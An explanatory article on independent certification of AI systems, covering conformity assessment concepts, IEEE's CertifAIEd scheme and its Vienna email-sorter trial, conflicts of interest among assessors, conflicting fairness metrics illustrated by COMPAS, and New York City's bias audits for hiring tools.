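# Certification of AI and Autonomous Systems by Independent Assessors

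## What is certification, and who does what in it?

Certification is a formal statement, issued after an assessment, that a product, process, person or organisation meets stated criteria. Everyday examples include the marks that Underwriters Laboratories gives to electrical goods and certificates under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. In artificial intelligence (AI), an assessor may examine software, how a company develops it, an individual engineer, or the company as a whole. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 the European Commission, Australia's Chief Scientist and the IEEE, an international association of engineers, had proposed AI certification or begun to build schemes for it, and that Malta had already opened one.

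Buyers and regulators rarely have the data or expertise to judge an AI system themselves, and the company that sells it benefits from a favourable judgement. Certification replaces the seller's judgement with an independent assessor's. How useful that judgement is depends on what the assessor can find out, which criteria apply, and how often the assessor certifies unfit products.

### The five roles

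Cihon and colleagues distinguish five roles. In an invented example, a company sells a program that marks school essays and wants a certificate that the program's marks stay close to those of experienced teachers and that pupils who write in a regional dialect lose no marks for it. The program is the *object* of certification. The company, which controls the object and asks for the certificate, is the *applicant*. An independent testing firm is the *assessor*, which gathers evidence and compares it with the criteria. The education ministry is the *certifier*, which reads the firm's findings and issues or refuses the certificate. The schools thinking of buying the program are the *audience*.

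One body often fills two of these roles. Many certifiers do their own assessing, and an engineer who sits an examination for a professional certificate is both object and applicant. A different organisation may have written the criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that companies worldwide seek to be certified against, but it certifies nobody itself and forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. A company that advertises itself as "ISO certified" holds a certificate from some other body, and a careful buyer will want to know which body issued it.

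The whole examination is called conformity assessment. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, divides it into steps. In the essay case, the testing firm first selects perhaps several thousand essays by pupils from different regions, then runs the program on them and measures the results. A reviewer considers whether this evidence is adequate, and someone decides whether it shows that the program meets the criteria. The ministry issues its statement only after that decision, in a step ISO calls attestation. During the next step, surveillance, the assessor repeats parts of the work at intervals so that the certificate stays valid. The ministry can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the program stops meeting the criteria. Attestation does not by itself give the buyer any contractual or legal guarantee.

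Each certificate also has a scope, which buyers tend to overlook. Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University described this problem in computer security in an interview with Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, an accredited laboratory checks one version of a product, in one configuration, against the vendor's own security claims. In 2024, her team matched known vulnerabilities to certified products and found that, excluding smartcards, about six in ten came to light after the certification date. Buyers can therefore learn little about a product's present condition from an old certificate, even if the laboratory did its work well, because some flaws become known only years later. The date and version matter at least as much on an AI certificate, because developers revise AI systems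 often and a system that keeps learning from its users can change without being revised.

### Tests, audits, declarations and licences

Testing is narrower than certification. A tester follows a set procedure to measure a characteristic of the object, such as how often the program and a teacher agree on a mark. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is good enough. An audit goes further, because the auditor compares evidence with requirements fixed in advance. An auditor might check whether the essay company kept its test essays out of the program's training data. Many audits end with a report but no certificate.

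A maker can also issue the statement itself, which ISO calls a declaration. ISO classifies assessments by who performs them. The first party is the maker or provider of the object being assessed, the second party is someone with a user's interest in it, such as a buyer, and the third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. A consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as first party, so a developer that hires outsiders to run its internal checks does not gain an independent assessor.

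Writers disagree about whether a maker's own declaration counts as certification. Cihon and colleagues call it "self-certification" and point out its conflict of interest, which audits and legal liability can sometimes reduce. ISO reserves "certification" for third parties. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), a world body for the field until 2026, rejected the idea of self-certification in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017). The narrower usage is clearer because a reader who sees the word "certified" can then assume that somebody other than the seller did the checking.

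A licence is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. The essay company may sell its program without a voluntary certificate and risks only losing customers who wanted one. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that if the law required the certificate before any sale, the certificate would work as a licence. The agency thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system, given how many products will contain one. Some, including OpenAI, told the agency that developers of the most capable future models could be required to hold a licence, mostly because they feared catastrophic misuse or accidents. Others answered that licensing would protect large companies from new competitors and slow the correction of errors in systems already in use.

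### Who checks the certifier?

A school that trusts the ministry's certificate is also trusting the testing firm behind it. Accreditation is meant to justify that trust. An accreditation body examines an assessor or certifier and formally attests that it is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Most such bodies are national: Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, gives the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada as examples. (The European Union has a further status, the notified body, for organisations that its member states designate to assess products under EU law.)

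Accreditation covers specific activities, so a laboratory's good record in electrical safety does not qualify it to assess essay-marking software. Rules specific to AI have begun to appear. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, the procedures by which an organisation governs its work on AI (ISO, 2025). Certifiers follow the standard in their audits, and accreditation bodies use it to assess the certifiers. A management-system certificate shows that an organisation follows defined procedures, but it does not show how any particular product behaves.

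Accreditation bodies in turn evaluate one another and recognise one another's results, which lets a certificate from one country count in another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has run the worldwide arrangement for this since 1 January 2026, when it replaced the International Accreditation Forum and its counterpart for laboratories.

Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO advises buyers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. In *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* ("On the credibility of certification systems"), the Göttingen agricultural economists Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2003) described accreditation in the food industry as largely a formality, with no supervision of the assessors' actual work. Some food schemes had therefore added a second layer of monitoring, in which the scheme's owner or the state checks the assessors. Accreditation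 practice may have tightened since 2003, but the distinction they drew between being able to do good assessments and actually doing them is still useful.

### Why buyers want certificates

Economists explain certificates by the gap between what a seller knows about a product and what a buyer can find out. The gap makes it hard for the buyer to choose a good supplier and then to make sure that the supplier keeps to the bargain. How hard depends on which quality of the product the buyer cares about. A school can see the price of the essay program before it buys, and it will discover within a week whether teachers find the program easy to use.

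Bias against a dialect is harder to detect. A school with a dozen pupils who write in the dialect cannot tell whether their low marks come from bias in the program or from the quality of the essays, but an organisation that collected marks from several hundred schools could. Qualities like this, which outsiders can establish only through repeated observation or at great cost, are called *credence attributes*. Cihon and colleagues include an AI system's fairness, its protection of privacy across many settings, and its safety against rare threats.

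Some facts leave no trace in the product. For example, no number of marked essays will reveal whether the company tested its program thoroughly before release. Such qualities are called *Potemkin attributes*, after the sham villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Jahn and colleagues, who trace the term to German economists of the 1990s, illustrate the difference with food. A laboratory can find a pollutant in a carrot, but it cannot test many claims about how or where a farmer grew it.

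The difference affects how well a market can work without certificates. If a seller makes a false claim about a credence attribute, a rival, a consumer group or the state may analyse the product and expose the claim. A seller who has advertised heavily would then lose that investment, so buyers have some reason to believe a well-known brand. Nobody outside the company can expose a false claim about a Potemkin attribute. Careless producers can therefore make the same claims as careful ones at lower cost, and because buyers cannot tell them apart, careful producers have trouble recovering their extra costs. Jahn and colleagues conclude that inspection of these attributes must take place during production. In AI, an assessor who can only query the finished system may learn about its credence attributes, but assessing its Potemkin attributes requires access to the company, its records and its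 staff.

The categories sometimes overlap. Cihon and colleagues reasonably list security under both, because outsiders can learn something about a system's defences by attacking it repeatedly, but other weaknesses are visible only to someone who can read the code.

### Two ways a scheme can fail

A scheme fails most plainly when the certificate states that the object meets the criteria and it does not. Cihon and colleagues, drawing on management research, call this *symbol-substance decoupling*. Wrongly refusing a certificate is also a failure of this kind. Their AI example is "ethics washing", in which a company proclaims ethical principles but does not enforce them in its products. In the essay case, decoupling would happen if the testing firm accepted the company's own assurance about dialect and the ministry issued the certificate, while the program kept marking those pupils down.

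Well-documented cases come from outside AI. *斩断虚假认证黑色产业链！市场监管总局公布6起典型案例* (李, 2026) reports six cases against certifiers that China's market regulator published in September 2026. A Beijing certifier that held official approval had skipped required site visits, forged the audit files and issued false conclusions. The authorities revoked its approval, confiscated about 4.18 million yuan of unlawful income and fined it 311,000 yuan. A Shanghai certifier, also officially approved at the time, found serious discrepancies in certified power banks and failed to suspend the certificates promptly.

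Delve, a startup founded in 2023, offered to speed up compliance work with AI agents. One of its founders said in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve scandal*. In March, an anonymous whistleblower accused the company of fabricating evidence for security certificates and audit reports and of steering customers to audit firms that approved them without real scrutiny, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, automation made the paperwork easier to produce and the auditors did not properly check it.

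In *means-ends decoupling*, a different fault, the applicant meets the criteria, but meeting them does not bring about the safety or fairness that the scheme's designers intended. Cihon and colleagues imagine a rule requiring AI developers to use a particular dataset because it represents different groups of people well. If the rule stays in place after better datasets appear, certified systems end up worse than they could have been. Criteria can also shift harm elsewhere, as when a performance standard forces developers to use more computing power and so more energy. The Schwartz Reisman Institute report found a related weakness in early drafts of management standards for AI. Some deliberately left open what "responsible" development means, so a company could follow every prescribed procedure in pursuit of a poor objective.

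The remedies for untrue certificates and misdirected criteria can conflict. Cihon and colleagues recommend preventing untrue certificates through repeated assessments by qualified, independent assessors who collect their own evidence, with serious consequences for failing. Precise criteria make these assessments easier. To prevent misdirected criteria, they recommend attention to context and to the applicant's internal culture, which are harder to check. They noticed this tension in a planned Danish label for data security and ethics, whose breadth might encourage companies to think about the whole problem but whose many criteria would make compliance difficult to achieve and to explain to the public.

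Neither fault is inevitable. Studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have the practices it calls for, and that companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and wealthier companies tend to adopt certification more thoroughly, so the kind of company that applies may explain part of the difference.

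### How much a buyer learns from a certificate

Even an honest assessor makes mistakes, and these reduce the value of a certificate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 applicants seek a safety certificate for one product each, and 200 of the products are unsafe. An assessor that passes 95% of the safe products and 30% of the unsafe ones will certify 760 safe products and 60 unsafe ones, 820 in all. A buyer who picks a certified product at random then has a 7.3% chance of getting an unsafe one, compared with 20% when picking from all 1,000.

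In general, let *b* be the share of applicants whose products are unsafe, *s* the share of safe products that the assessor passes, and *u* the share of unsafe products that it passes. The unsafe share among certified products is then

*bu* / (*bu* + (1 − *b*)*s*).

The table keeps *b* at 20% and *s* at 95% and varies only *u*.

| Unsafe products that pass | Certificates issued | Unsafe products among them | Unsafe share |
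|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 770 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 30% | 820 | 60 | 7.3% |
| 80% | 920 | 160 | 17.4% |
| 95% | 950 | 190 | 20.0% |

If an assessor passes 80% of the unsafe products, 17.4% of certified products are unsafe, and the buyer is hardly better off than without certification. In the last row, the assessor passes safe and unsafe products at the same rate, so the certificate carries no information. This is hard to detect from the number of successful applicants, which rises only from 770 to 950 across the table.

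The share of wrong certificates also depends on the mix of applicants. Jahn and colleagues argue that suppliers mostly want the certificate with the least trouble, so they have a reason to choose an assessor known for leniency. If the assessor that certifies 80% of unsafe products attracted 500 of them among its 1,000 applicants, it would certify 475 safe products and 400 unsafe ones, and nearly 46% of its certificates would be wrong.

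A buyer rarely knows any of these rates. Jahn and colleagues call the label itself a Potemkin good for consumers, who can hardly judge its criteria or the quality of the checking behind it. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010) models buyers who are unsure which standard a label stands for. In the model, even slight uncertainty makes a voluntary label less valuable to the firms that adopt it, and can make it worthless to them. Buyers grow most suspicious of a label when it appears on a product with a bad reputation, so the label does least for a good product that people wrongly distrust. Each additional label makes the confusion worse. In another model, Creane, Jeitschko and Sim found that certification can leave a market worse off overall when it is costly or makes errors.

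## What did the IEEE call for, and how does its certification work?

The call appears in the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a report on the ethics of machines that act with some independence from people. Volunteers wrote it for an IEEE-hosted initiative on the subject. They released drafts for public discussion in December 2016 and December 2017, and a first full edition in 2019. The title of the 2016 draft referred to "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems" (AI/AS), but from 2017 on they wrote "autonomous and intelligent systems" (A/IS). They seem to have grown wary of the older term, since the 2019 introduction refers to "so-called 'Artificial Intelligence'".

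In 2019, the IEEE complained that sellers market AI and autonomous systems as more than they are. For example, a car can download a new self-parking function whose limits no independent reviewer has established, and no organisation can approve or restrict a companion robot whose maker promises that it will watch your children. The IEEE therefore called for a scheme in which independent assessors certify products as "safe and ethically sound". It recommended an independent, internationally coordinated body, "akin to ISO", to oversee whether products meet ethical criteria. The body's work would include a certification process and would continue after products are released, as they change and interact with other products.

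The comparison with ISO is only partly apt, because ISO does not certify anyone itself. The authors also ask for a "ratings and approval system", and their reading list includes a law article called "An FDA for Algorithms", named after the US agency that approves medicines. They do not settle whether certification should be compulsory or who should pay for it. They expect that developers will probably be unable to guarantee for the foreseeable future that their systems operate as intended, so the kind of certificate they wanted could not guarantee this either.

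Twelve people contributed to the chapter. Their co-chairs were Corinne Cath-Speth, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Raja Chatila, a Paris roboticist who also chaired the whole initiative. According to a notice at the front of the report, its views are those of the authors and not necessarily IEEE policy. The call for certification therefore came from one committee of volunteers, whose recommendation the IEEE published. The IEEE later built a certification scheme, though a more modest one than the committee had described.

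### From ECPAIS to CertifAIEd

The scheme began in 2018 as the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS). Volunteers from fields including law, computing, safety and auditing wrote its criteria. They started with transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, and later added privacy. For each quality, they listed *drivers* that promote it and *inhibitors* that work against it. The IEEE's transparency criteria have six drivers, including competent governance and clear information for users, and three inhibitors, including fear of liability and the wish to protect trade secrets. The volunteers included inhibitors because staff shortages, technical limits and office culture can frustrate good intentions.

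I-Connect007, an electronics trade outlet, reported that during the programme's second phase the IEEE planned to release a new service in the autumn of 2020. The service became CertifAIEd, and its first trial on a working product ended in 2021.

CertifAIEd covers only part of what the 2019 report recommended. One of the report's eight general principles is effectiveness, meaning that makers and operators should provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose. CertifAIEd has no separate criteria for effectiveness or safety, although some of its transparency criteria call for accuracy figures and its strictest level applies to products that could injure people. The IEEE also has a commercial interest in the scheme that the committee's independent body might not have had. It writes the criteria, authorises the assessors, and plans to license its materials to partner firms that set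 their own prices.

### From first enquiry to certificate

An assessment has four phases, which the IEEE describes in a leaflet for applicants. In the first, *enquiry*, an authorised assessor meets the applicant to agree on the product, the scope, the timetable and the budget. The essay-marking company from the previous section might submit its program for use in secondary schools only, and the certificate would then cover no other use.

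The second phase is *ethical profiling*. The assessor and the applicant agree on which human values the product affects and how strongly, and use this to draw up a risk profile. The profile determines which of the four sets of criteria, or *suites*, apply. Marks that disadvantage pupils who write in dialect would point to the algorithmic bias suite, and storing children's essays would point to the privacy suite. The profile also determines how many criteria the applicant must meet. A low-impact product must meet the smallest subset of a suite, a medium-impact product a larger subset, and a product that could harm health, safety or welfare every criterion in the suite. Applicants therefore help decide how much they must prove, and a low rating saves them work.

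In the third phase, *assessment*, the assessor gives the applicant the relevant criteria, and the applicant collects evidence for each. The assessor explains what the criteria mean and comments on the evidence. The applicant then submits a *Case for Ethics*, a document that explains how the product meets the criteria and includes the evidence.

The published criteria come with a scoring method. Some requirements are mandatory and others only recommended. The reviewer first checks the mandatory ones for critical failings, then gives a score from 1 to 5. A 3 means the applicant meets the baseline and is usually enough to pass, though riskier elements may need a higher score. The overall score combines results on several subordinate goals, so an applicant can get a 3 with uneven results, but the check for critical failings should catch the worst gaps.

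In the last phase, a *certifier*, also authorised by the IEEE, reviews the Case for Ethics and related material independently of the assessor. The certifier writes a report, often with suggestions for improvement, then issues the certificate, grants the mark and enters the product in a registry.

The rules for renewal are less clear. In its accountability criteria, the IEEE writes that a certification is valid for a set period and loses force as technology, law and public expectations change, but it does not give the length of that period, which a buyer would need to know. *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage*, a promotional IEEE article, lists regular recertification among "best practices" for keeping a certificate credible.

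### Two criteria and the evidence for them

Each suite has three levels of detail, and the IEEE has published the top one. One transparency criterion at that level requires that a user be "able to challenge an AIS decision effectively and efficiently" (AIS stands for autonomous intelligent system). The evidence the IEEE lists for this includes a mechanism for making such challenges. The essay company could submit the online form that teachers use to dispute a mark, and its rule that a human examiner then rereads the essay. To judge whether challenges work "effectively", an assessor would also want to know how many teachers had used the form, how long they waited and how often the mark changed. The published list does not require those figures, so the rigour of the check depends largely on the assessor.

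One requirement in the accountability suite, which the IEEE marks for high-impact products, is to "demonstrate human oversight capability throughout the product, service, or system life cycle." As evidence, the IEEE expects human review in proportion to the risk and tools, built in from the design phase, that help people understand the system's behaviour. For a thermostat, a focused review at design and manufacture is enough, with ordinary product liability afterwards. A healthcare robot or a program that makes decisions about employees needs human review for as long as it is in use.

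Some of the listed evidence is poorly suited to showing whether a system meets the requirement. One transparency criterion includes the instruction to "avoid bias and discrimination" in the system's architecture. The evidence listed alongside it includes consent records, opt-out arrangements, communication policies and the names of the major shareholders, none of which would reveal that a program gives lower marks to people who write in dialect. A separate suite of criteria covers bias, and applicants should face harder questions there, but a company that sought certification for transparency alone could supply every item on this list without measuring bias.

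Some of the other criteria cover the product's behaviour. An applicant must log the system's response to every input, send the logs to a central server for audit, and report the accuracy of both the AI components and the whole system. Most of the remaining evidence concerns the organisation, such as reporting charts, risk officers, manuals and policies. Documents like these are suitable evidence for Potemkin attributes, such as careful testing before release, but weaker evidence of fairness, which an assessor can measure by running the program.

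The volunteers foresaw that applicants might meet the wording of a criterion but miss its purpose. They listed "rubber stamping" among the inhibitors of accountability and described it as minimal effort to conform, or appear to conform, for the sake of ethics washing. Assessors therefore have grounds to mark down a perfunctory submission if they can recognise one from the file.

### The Vienna email sorter

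The first product to go through CertifAIEd was a program that sorts email. It belongs to Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna that runs public transport, energy supply, cemeteries and other services for more than two million customers. Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the company, described the trial in an article for the IEEE, and almost everything known about the case comes from him. He was not a neutral observer, because he worked for the applicant and had called the first results of ECPAIS "very promising" before the trial, in a statement that I-Connect007 published.

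Wien Energie, the group's energy supplier, receives more than 1,000 customer emails a day. An employee used to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories, which determined the team that would answer. At just under 30 seconds an email, this took up one person's whole working day. Years of manual sorting had left the company with several hundred thousand labelled emails, which it used from 2019 to train a program to do the job. An employee still reads every sorted email and decides what to do and how to reply, so a wrong category would usually delay the response.

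Neppel, Schabus and colleagues (2022), in *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* ("AI in public administration"), reported that the company first described the program, its purpose and the people it affected to an international panel of five IEEE experts. The panel then rated how likely the program was to undermine each of 26 ethical values, such as dignity, trust and the avoidance of discrimination, in concrete situations. It classed the program as low-risk and chose accountability as the most relevant suite. Because of the low rating, the company had to address only part of that suite, which still came to 43 criteria.

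Some of the 43 criteria were technical. The company had to explain how it analysed the program's errors, how it limited false positives and how it tuned the settings that govern training. Others concerned the organisation, including the authority people kept over the program and how the company avoided delay and indifference when problems arose. Its evidence included system designs, screenshots, data analyses, strategy papers, job descriptions and minutes of meetings. The slide that sets out the steps includes the comment "Einiges an Arbeit" ("quite a bit of work"), and the resulting Case for Ethics ran to 150 pages.

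The panel gave its view of how far the company had met each criterion and what could be better, and confirmed that the program deserved certification. IEEE (2021) announced in November that Vienna had become the first city in the world to earn the mark.

The trial showed that a company could complete the procedure and learn from it. Schabus valued the experts' suggestions and judged the scrutiny sufficient to protect the people affected. He gives no error rate for the program and no example of a criterion on which the panel thought it fell short. He says the experts worked from the company's explanations and documents, and does not mention them testing the program on emails they chose themselves. A reader considering the scheme asked in a comment below the article for the full report and the lists of 26 values and 43 criteria.

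The publicity also overstated the certificate's scope. The IEEE speaks of a certified city, but the panel examined one email sorter at one city-owned company. In its promotional material, the IEEE quotes Peter Weinelt, a senior city official, who said that data protection must come first when using AI and that Vienna had its program ethically certified for that reason. But the panel assessed the program for accountability. The published accountability criteria touch on data protection, for instance by requiring someone to be responsible for it, but the IEEE has a separate privacy suite, which the panel did not choose for this program.

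### Assessors, products and newer certificates

The pool of assessors has grown quickly. In November 2024, the IEEE reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries, according to Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*. By July 2026, the IEEE's public list had about 300 names, just under half of them lead assessors, the higher grade. In 2024, candidates typically took a four- to five-day course and sat an exam. The IEEE then evaluated each candidate's written "Case for Competence" before authorising them.

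Certified products are much harder to count. In November 2026, the IEEE's page on product certification linked to a registry but gave no total. Five years after Vienna's certification, the association's promotional article on the business benefits of the mark offers it as the only case study. Growth in the number of assessors is weak evidence of demand for certificates, because people also take assessor courses to advance their careers or learn the subject.

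The IEEE now sells a certificate for individuals as well. Applicants need at least a year's experience of using AI at work, and must take a course on the four suites and how to apply them, then pass an exam. The certificate lasts three years. The IEEE aims it at human resources staff, lawyers, insurance underwriters and policymakers as well as developers. Employing certified professionals does not make a company's products certified.

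In 2026, the IEEE also offered an "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. A lead assessor pays for an annual licence, carries out what the IEEE calls a "basic review" of a product, and submits it to a register on the company's behalf. The IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for product certification. It also lists as a benefit that the logo "proves company dedication to ethical AI", which is a strong claim to base on a basic review. Buyers could easily confuse the logo with the certification mark because both carry the same brand.

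| | Product certification | "Assessed with" logo | Professional certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An AI product, service or system | An AI product, service or system | A person |
| Basis | Case for Ethics and certifier's review | Basic review by a licensed assessor | Course and exam |
| Term | Limited, length not stated | Yearly registry listing | Three years |
| Published fee | Depends on size and scope; $2,999 to upgrade from "Assessed with" | $499 a year from the company, $999 a year from the assessor | $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for others, with the self-study course |

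Most recently, in October 2026, the IEEE Standards Association's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026) promoted certification for children's AI products as a way to help ensure ethical design, independent testing and continuing accountability for safety. The companion robot the committee used as an example in 2019 would be an obvious candidate.

### What the mark attests

The IEEE describes its mark in several ways. It states on its product page that the mark attests that a system conforms to ethical criteria. On an earlier Q&A page, it wrote that the mark demonstrates the organisation's "effort" to give users a more trustworthy experience. Its European office describes an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation. These claims differ, because a product can fall short of the criteria despite its maker's efforts, and a well-governed company can release a biased program.

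On the published evidence, the mark seems best described as certifying governance. Leaving aside the dispute over what counts as ethical, a buyer who sees it can reasonably infer that a company documented how it built and supervises a named product, and that an assessor and a certifier found the documents adequate under the chosen suites. The buyer would have to ask whether anyone outside the company measured the product's errors or fairness, because this varies by case. In its leaflet for applicants, the IEEE goes much further and suggests that the mark indicates to the public that a product supports people's autonomy and freedoms, which a company certified only for accountability would not have shown.

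The promotional article also describes the mark as external validation that systems meet "recognized international standards". The IEEE's transparency criteria carry a notice that the document is not an IEEE standard, did not go through the consensus process that produces one, and is supplied "with all faults". Such disclaimers are common in technical publishing and do not make the criteria bad, but a buyer that requires conformity with an international standard should not accept the mark as proof of it.

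### Assessors who also advise

The IEEE advertises product certification as an "independent ethical assessment", but its assessors also do a good deal of advising. They agree the risk profile with the applicant, explain the criteria and comment on the evidence before the applicant submits it. The IEEE advises companies to choose an authorised assessor "to guide the process". In its FAQ, it offers companies consultation to help their products meet ethical goals, a formal assessment of those products, and preparation of the certification documents.

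There is a good argument for some of this help, because small firms rarely employ anyone who knows AI ethics, and an applicant who misunderstands a criterion will submit useless evidence. An assessor can explain a criterion and still be free to judge the answer. But an assessor who has proposed a remedy, or helped to write the Case for Ethics, is partly judging their own work and will find it awkward to reject. The applicant also chooses the assessor, so lenient assessors have the same commercial advantage that Jahn and colleagues saw in the food industry.

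The IEEE's public rules barely address the problem. The same page of questions and answers has one provision on separating services, which is that a firm offering training as well as assessment or certification should keep the training separate. This does not bar an assessor from advising an applicant and then assessing the result. Each assessor also signs an agreement with the IEEE about what they expect of each other, and it may contain stricter terms.

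The IEEE also encourages companies and public agencies to have authorised assessors on their own staff. These assessors can improve a product, but under ISO's definitions their assessments are first-party, whatever their qualifications. LG AI Research, a South Korean developer of AI systems, became the first organisation in the country to qualify as an authorised assessor in 2024, according to IEEE's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities*. It also announced that it would help lead the development of international standards with the IEEE. If LG AI Research assessed its own systems, the result would not be independent, despite the authorisation. If a competitor hired it as an assessor, the competitor would have to show its internal documents to a rival.

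The main safeguard is the certifier, who reviews the file separately and can refuse the certificate. This review should catch weak arguments and missing evidence, but it is less likely to catch a problem that the applicant and the assessor both left out of the file, unless the certifier asks for more than they submitted. According to an IEEE flyer, certifiers may also draw on authorised assessors for support, so the two roles share a pool of people with the same training. The published steps for the "Assessed with" logo include no certifier, so the assessor who advised the company may be the only outsider who judges the product.

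## Can an outside assessor judge whether a system is ethical?

An assessor doesn't need a moral view to measure how often a program makes mistakes. To certify the program as ethical, the assessor also needs criteria for which mistakes matter and how many are too many, and reasonable people disagree about both. The essay-marking company could argue that an examination in standard English should reward standard English. A parent could answer that it should reward the quality of a pupil's argument, whatever the dialect. If an assessor finds that dialect speakers get four fewer marks out of a hundred than other pupils for equally good arguments, the company and the parent can both accept the finding and still disagree about whether the program is fair.

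An assessor can judge whether a system meets stated ethical criteria, but has no special authority on whether those criteria are the right ones. How much this limits a certificate depends on what the certification scheme checks.

### Outcomes, procedures and documents

Some schemes check outcomes. The assessor measures what the system does to people, for instance by running the essay program on matched essays with and without dialect. Others check the company's decision-making procedures, such as whether it consulted dialect speakers before it set the marking rules and whether it recorded what it gave up when it chose one rule over another. A scheme can also check documentation alone, by confirming that the file contains a bias policy, minutes of meetings and the name of a responsible manager.

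A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on another. A company can consult widely and still release a program that marks down dialect speakers, and it can keep minutes of a meeting that changed nothing. CertifAIEd relies heavily on documentation, which is the easiest to assess because people with opposed moral views will usually agree on whether a document exists, but which reveals the least about how the system treats people.

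Outcomes reveal the most, but a scheme that checks them has to choose a measure, and the choice is a moral one.

### Why "fair" has no single test

Researchers have defined fairness in several precise ways and proved that some of these definitions conflict. Much of this work followed a dispute over COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, because roughly the same share of those rated high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

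Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the difference ProPublica had found was a direct consequence of the equality Northpointe had defended. Her proof relates four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
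- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program rated low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the program rated high-risk.

For any program that sorts people into high and low risk,

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting people. The first factor is the number of reoffenders for each person who does not reoffend. The last factor is the share of reoffenders whom the program flags as high-risk, and the middle factor is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. The product of all three is the number of wrong flags for each person who does not reoffend, which is the false positive rate.

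Suppose a system has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Others flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged people who reoffend (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Reoffenders missed (FNR) | 20% | 20% |
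| Others wrongly flagged (FPR) | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |

A high-risk rating is equally reliable in groups A and B, but a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one in group A. Suppose a court requires equal false positive rates, and the developer raises group B's rate to 20% while still missing 20% of reoffenders. In group B, the program then correctly flags 160 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 other people, so a high-risk rating is right only half the time.

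Better engineering can reduce the conflict, but only equal base rates or perfect predictions can eliminate it. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. These base rates are also open to challenge because they include only offences known to the authorities.

People disagree about which fairness measure should take priority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the choice depends on the use. For detention, it favours equal false positive rates across groups, because each false positive is a person held who would not have offended. For a medical screening test that leads only to further checks, equal false negative rates may matter more. A doctor who applies one cut-off to all patients needs a given score to mean the same probability in every group.

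The philosophy paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, even in criminal justice. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives one reason to doubt this measure: a developer can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate by making predictions for that group worse. If the program ignores information that separates dangerous defendants from harmless ones, the error rates may match, but the court then detains people who are "simply unlucky" instead of those who pose the most risk.

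An assessor can calculate any of these rates correctly, but the data provide no basis for choosing among them. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A certificate of fairness must therefore state which measure the assessor used, for which groups, at what cut-off and on what data. If a certificate omitted those details, Northpointe could have advertised COMPAS as certified fair because it met one measure, even though it failed another.

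### New York's bias audits

The main evidence on how outside checks of fairness work in practice comes from hiring. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first to require such audits of commercial software. The audit does not lead to a certificate, and this law does not stop an employer from using a tool after publishing a bad result.

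The auditor's main task is to calculate an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the highest gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. A ratio below 0.8 would breach the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines on employment discrimination. The city's law does not adopt this rule or any other threshold.

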